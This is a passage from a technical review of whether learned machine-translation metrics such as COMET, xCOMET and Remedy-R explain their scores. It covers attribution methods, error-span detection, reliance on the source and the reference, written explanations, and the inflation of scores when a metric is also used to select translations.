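Word alignment gave the best explanations of COMET, but the ranking does not depend on the layers that compute the score, as was also true of Huawei's entry. Rei and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study how those layers combine the sentence vectors.

They also ran the alignment method on plain XLM-R, which had never learned to score translations. Each cell again gives AUC and recall at top-K.

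| Words aligned to | Plain XLM-R | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.610 / 0.289 | 0.614 / 0.301 |
| Reference | 0.664 / 0.331 | 0.679 / 0.352 |
| Both | 0.657 / 0.328 | 0.669 / 0.350 |

With alignment to the reference, plain XLM-R scores 0.164 above the chance AUC of 0.5, and COMET scores 0.179 above it. More than nine-tenths of COMET's above-chance agreement with human marks was therefore present before it learned from any ratings. Rei and colleagues emphasise the remaining improvement, which suggests that training adjusted the word vectors to reflect errors better. It appears for every language pair but is small.

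XLM-R is part of COMET, so COMET may still use the information it provides. The comparison shows that this information is available to the scoring layers, but not that they use it. Rei and colleagues claim more in their abstract, where they write that the metrics "leverage token-level information" attributable to translation errors. They did not test whether replacing the highlighted words changes the score, so their claim remains unproven for COMET.

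The gradient methods are more closely connected to the score. Rei and colleagues point out that these methods account for the whole network and that earlier work had found them faithful. Yet the plain gradient norm agrees least with the experts for both metrics, with an AUC of 0.582 for COMET. COMET's score may often depend on words that are not errors. Sensitivity may also be a poor guide to errors, because changing a correct word can lower the score and changing a wrong one can raise it. Attention × gradient does better, and its results on UniTE are the paper's best evidence that a metric's score uses information about errors. However, it uses a lot of memory because it has to store all the gradients.

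### Does COMET use the source?

Aligning COMET's words to the reference gave better explanations than aligning them to the source, and using both did not help. Rei and colleagues suggest from this that metrics with access to a reference "may largely ignore source information" in some cases. But plain XLM-R, which does not score translations at all, has nearly the same gap between reference and source (0.054 in AUC, compared with COMET's 0.065), and this weakens the inference. The gap probably arises because matching words within one language is easier than matching them across two.

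Moghe and colleagues later used COMET's word alignments to mark error spans and scored these spans with F1, which combines the share of marked spans that are right with the share of true errors found. The score was 26.2 out of 100 with the reference and only 4 with the source. They conclude that COMET uses very little information from the source, but their result could also reflect the difficulty of aligning words across languages.

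Other parts of ACES test the scores directly. In some examples, only the source shows which translation is right. For instance, the source may show that a baker is a woman, while the reference doesn't specify the baker's sex. A metric that ignores the source should choose correctly about half the time.

| Metric | Texts it compares with the translation | Average τ | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
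| BERTScore | reference | −0.001 | 50% |
| UniTE | source and reference | 0.027 | 51% |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 0.333 | 67% |
| UniTE | source | 0.552 | 78% |
| CometKiwi | source | 0.557 | 78% |

COMET-22 (probably the 2022 ensemble here too) clearly uses the source. UniTE uses it much less when it also has a reference, so joint encoding does not guarantee that a metric uses the source. Both have more information than the metrics without a reference, but do worse. COMET-22 also has a bias that does not show in its average. It nearly always chose correctly when the source referred to a woman, but only 19% of the time when it referred to a man in an occupation stereotypically associated with women.

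Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, measured how much the source and the reference each affect COMET's score. They scored 6,902 good translations from ACES, in 14 language directions, three times each: with the correct source and reference, with an unrelated source, and with an unrelated reference. COMET's average score was 0.882 with the correct texts. It fell by 0.042 when they replaced the source and by 0.435 when they replaced the reference. Replacing the reference had the larger effect for 99.5% of the translations.

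Replacing the source lowered COMET's score in 98% of cases, so the source does affect the score. For English–German, the average drop was 0.048. That is about a quarter of the distance between COMET's average score and its 5th percentile in Rei and colleagues' data, so it could change how two similar translations rank. But the drop is still far too small, because a translation of a different sentence is worthless to the reader, however well it matches the reference.

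Replacing the source or reference with an unrelated text is an extreme test that COMET's training would not have prepared it for. The two normally agree in the training data, so training gives the network little information about which to weight more when they conflict. But other metrics that use all three texts depend on the reference much less. Replacing the reference had about 10 times the effect of replacing the source for COMET, compared with 1.5 times for xCOMET, a later metric from Martins and colleagues, and 1.34 times for Google's MetricX-24. For translations out of English, the two replacements affected MetricX-24 almost equally.

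## Are metrics that mark their own errors more trustworthy?

Attribution methods try to explain a score by examining the inner workings of a metric built only to give scores. Developers can instead train a metric to mark errors itself, as Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) did in *xCOMET*, with Martins as the last-named author. Their metric returns a score and a list of error spans, each graded minor, major or critical.

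### How xCOMET produces spans and a score

xCOMET exists in two sizes, XL with 3.5 billion parameters and XXL with 10.7 billion. Like UniTE, it reads the translation in one pass with the source, the reference or both. Two output layers share the encoder. One computes a sentence score, and the other labels every piece of a word in the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. The training loss combines the two:

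loss = (1 − λ) × score loss + λ × label loss

The team changed λ, and the data, over three phases:

1. About a million direct assessments in 36 language pairs taught the network to score sentences. This phase used no labels.
2. About 176,000 MQM samples in 14 language pairs taught it to label errors, with λ at 0.983.
3. About 25,000 translations, each annotated by three experts, brought the emphasis back to the score, with λ at 0.055.

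Critical errors are rare in MQM data, so the team added artificial ones in the last two phases. They replaced some translations with unrelated sentences and repeated a phrase up to ten times in others.

When a reference is available, xCOMET runs three times: with the source, with the reference and with both. It averages the label probabilities from the three runs and joins neighbouring errors into spans. It then turns the spans into a score of their own, much as MQM does:

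e = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors

span score = (25 − e) / 25, or 0 if e is 25 or more

The final score is a weighted sum:

final score = 1/9 source + 1/3 reference + 1/3 both + 2/9 span score

A single major error gives a span score of 0.8, which takes 2/9 × 0.2 = 0.044 off the final score.

### Do the spans explain the score?

The spans fully account for the part of the score weighted 2/9. The remaining 7/9 comes from the sentence-score layer, which does not use the labels. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that they built no mechanism to make the two layers agree, so xCOMET can give a low score to a translation in which it marks no errors. It resembles COMET with a separate error detector attached, except that the two parts share an encoder.

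The team suggests that the two layers agree because they share an encoder. In the XXL model, the span score correlates with the three sentence scores at 0.77 to 0.82. Some agreement is inevitable because both layers learned to predict human judgments. But the span score and the final score correlate with the experts' scores at only 0.53 and 0.61. If human judgments were the only link, the two scores would more likely correlate at about 0.3, the product of these figures. The layers therefore seem to make many of the same mistakes, as they would if they used the same information. To prove that a marked word lowered the sentence score, the team would still have to correct the word and score the translation again.

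Users who want a score that the spans explain completely could use the span score alone, which is less accurate than the full score but about as good as COMET. On news translations from WMT 2022, the XXL model's span score had an average correlation of 0.525 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.609 for the full score and 0.507 for the 2022 version of COMET. The spans still don't explain why the network labels a particular word as an error.

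### Planted errors and missing text

Guerreiro and colleagues also added errors to English translations in which xCOMET had found none. The table shows the percentage of altered translations in which xCOMET still marked no errors.

| Planted error | Chinese–English, XL | Chinese–English, XXL | Hebrew–English, XL | Hebrew–English, XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | 3.7 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
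| Replaced text | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Negation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Number | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Name | 3.7 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

xCOMET shows much less of COMET's weakness on numbers and names. One likely reason, the team suggests, is that its training data included planted errors and other bad translations. The larger model missed more added and replaced text in Chinese–English, though some of those changes were close to harmless paraphrases.

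Changes to negations, numbers and names typically lowered the XXL model's score by about 20 points out of 100 on Chinese–English. Marking a single critical span directly lowers the score by only about 9 points (2/9 × 0.4 = 0.089). Unless xCOMET marked several spans, more than half of the drop came from the sentence scores. This is the best evidence that both parts of the metric respond to the same errors.

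Spans can only cover words that are present. In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) compared their own metric, which writes an assessment before it gives a score, with others on extreme cases. The table shows average scores out of 100, with a reference available.

| Translation | COMET (2022) | xCOMET | Remedy-R (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 57 | 74 | 0 |
| Copy of the source | 70 | 82 | 3 |
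| In the wrong language | 68 | 86 | 8 |
| Unrelated to the source | 45 | 20 | 1 |

xCOMET improved on COMET only for unrelated translations, a kind of error that its developers had added to the training data. An empty translation has no words to label, so by the formula its span score is a perfect 1. The absence of marks agrees with the high score, and both are wrong.

### How accurately can metrics locate errors?

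Researchers usually measure this with F1, calculated over characters instead of whole spans. On the WMT 2022 news data, xCOMET-XXL averaged 28.0 out of 100, while GPT-4, prompted with five examples, reached 26.2.

Later language models have not clearly overtaken it. For WMT 2025, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to list errors and their severity. They tested it during development on WMT 2024 data, with these F1 scores:

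| System | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 25.4 | 11.0 | 24.9 | 20.5 |
| GemSpanEval | 21.8 | 13.7 | 25.3 | 20.3 |

Gemma 3 without this training scored 28.4 on Japanese–Chinese, better than either. Even a version of GemSpanEval trained on the Japanese–Chinese test data itself reached only 37.1. Juraska and colleagues suspect that the results depend heavily on the annotators, whose habits differ between years and languages.

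Google's quality scores come from MetricX-25, a separate 12-billion-parameter network that marks no errors, so GemSpanEval's spans do not explain them.

The WMT 2025 evaluation task covered 16 language pairs, with xCOMET as a baseline for error detection. All the teams that entered the error detection part used large language models. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that systems still fell well short of human annotators in locating errors and judging their severity, and that results varied widely between languages. The task also differed between language pairs, since annotators often marked a whole passage as wrong in English–Maasai but mostly marked short, isolated errors in Czech–German.

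False alarms are another problem. In *xTower*, Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2024) ran xCOMET-XL without references on 24,781 translations from WMT 2023. It marked 108,507 error spans, 56% more than the 69,564 that human annotators marked. For its 2026 evaluation, WMT (2026) added a task in which systems must decide whether a translation contains any error. The explanation tasks of 2021 and 2022 did not test this.

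### Do highlights help translators?

More accurate error highlights do not necessarily make editing faster or better. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied 42 professional editors correcting machine translations in two language directions. They compared four kinds of highlighting, including marks from humans, from a trained error detector and from model uncertainty. They logged the editors' work and had people assess the results.

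The effect of the highlights depended strongly on the subject area, the language and the editor's speed. Human and automatic highlights differed only modestly. Human highlights are about the most accurate an editor could expect, so a metric with a higher F1 might not help editors much.

Human marks are also an uncertain standard. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues compared 14 ways of finding errors across 12 translation directions, using several sets of human labels. Some methods were trained on labelled errors, while others needed no labels and looked for signs of error, such as uncertainty, inside the translation system. The trained methods showed weaknesses when annotators disagreed, and the results suggested that the methods without labels have more potential than their limited use implies. Rankings based on a single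 annotator were fragile, so a detector may have a slightly higher F1 only because it shares that annotator's habits. Highlights taken from the translation system show where that system was unsure, so they don't explain why a metric gave its score.

### Explanations in words

A highlight shows where an error may be, but not what is wrong. In 2023 the Eval4NLP workshop asked teams to prompt language models to score translations and summaries, without training the models further. Teams could also submit explanations, but only two did, according to *The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task* (Leiter, Opitz and colleagues, 2023).

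Two annotators compared the two teams' explanations for 50 summaries, but not for any translations. One annotator preferred the first team's explanation in 27 cases, and the other annotator preferred it in 24. They agreed 56% of the time, little more than chance. Many explanations were vague, such as "The summary has a good coherence and fluency". The annotators saw the scores but only chose which explanation they preferred, so the experiment did not test whether the explanations matched the scores.

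xTower, a 13-billion-parameter language model from Martins, Treviso and others, explains errors that people or xCOMET have already marked. Its input is the source, the marked translation and a rough quality grade. It explains each marked error and then writes a corrected translation. The team trained it on explanations that GPT-4 had written for human-marked errors. In one of these, the German translation of "avalanche beacons" means "avalanche signs", and GPT-4 explains that beacons are devices for finding people under snow.

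Annotators rated how closely xTower's explanations related to the marked errors, on a scale from 0 to 6. The averages were 4.3 to 4.4 for human marks but only 3.4 to 3.5 for xCOMET's. The team then sorted the explanations into four groups:

| Marked span | Explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | accurate | 31.3% |
| Real error | inaccurate | 14.1% |
| No error | valuable, for example because it points out that nothing is wrong | 27.8% |
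| No error | worthless | 26.8% |

The explanations in the third group may help an editor, but they contradict the metric. When xTower rejects one of xCOMET's error marks, xCOMET's score stays the same. xTower has no access to how xCOMET calculates the score, so it can explain a translation error but not the score itself. Treviso and colleagues did not test the explanations against the scores, and they warn that the explanations may not reflect xTower's own reasoning either.

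Remedy-R comes closer to explaining its own score. It comments on a translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness before giving a score from 0 to 100, so the comments can influence the score. Tan and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 pairs of translations. They rewarded it if its two scores ranked a pair as the human scores did, and rewarded it more if they were also close to the human scores. The reward did not depend on the quality of the comments. The team tried penalizing poor comments, but this barely changed the accuracy of the scores, and they left the penalty out of the main version.

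Tan and colleagues tested what they call faithfulness by having GPT-4o-mini rate Remedy-R's comments on translations of 900 source sentences. The average rating rose from 76.9 for the smallest version of Remedy-R to 79.5 for the largest. But GPT-4o-mini judged the comments only against the source and the translation, so the test measures whether the criticism is plausible, not whether it led to Remedy-R's score.

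A second experiment used the comments as advice for revision. A 14-billion-parameter translation model raised its xCOMET-XXL average from 68.2 to 70.4 when it revised its own work without advice, and to 71.6 with Remedy-R's comments. The comments evidently contain useful information. But the team reports no test of whether Remedy-R's score depends on them, such as deleting a criticism and having Remedy-R score the translation again.

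### When a metric also chooses the translations

Developers increasingly use metrics to train translation systems or to pick the best of several translations. If they then evaluate the result with the same metric or a closely related one, the score can rise more than the quality does. Pombal, Guerreiro, Martins and a colleague call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) and propose ways to reduce it.

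xTower's results contain an example of how it can arise. The team used CometKiwi to decide whether to keep an original translation or replace it with xTower's correction. The table shows average scores for English–German, with error spans from xCOMET. BLEURT is a learned metric from Google.

| Metric | All corrections | Selection with CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 77.0 | 80.1 |
| COMET | 81.3 | 82.2 |
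| BLEURT | 52.7 | 52.4 |

CometKiwi's score rose by 3.1 points and COMET's by 0.9, while BLEURT's fell slightly. Without human ratings, we can't tell which metric is right, but CometKiwi's increase is clearly weak evidence of improvement because the procedure selected for it. Selection can also bring broader gains, as on Hebrew–English, where all three scores rose, BLEURT's by 1.5 points.

Lavie and colleagues looked for the same effect at WMT 2025, where some translation systems had used metrics in training. They removed the systems likely to have done so and recalculated how well each metric ranked the rest. Metrics that developers often use in training then agreed better with human rankings, especially the COMET family. The score of GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model also used as a judge, hardly changed, going from 0.849 to 0.840.

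An explanation is unlikely to reveal this fault because it comes from the same network as the score. If xCOMET does not detect a certain kind of error, it neither marks the error nor lowers the score for it. A translation system trained to raise xCOMET's score may learn to avoid errors, but it may also learn to make errors that xCOMET misses, and the list of marked errors gets shorter in both cases. Developers need human ratings, or at least an unrelated metric, to tell these cases apart. Attribution methods have a similar problem, since they rank the words of one translation and cannot show that a score is too high compared with human judgment. Lavie and colleagues therefore advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.
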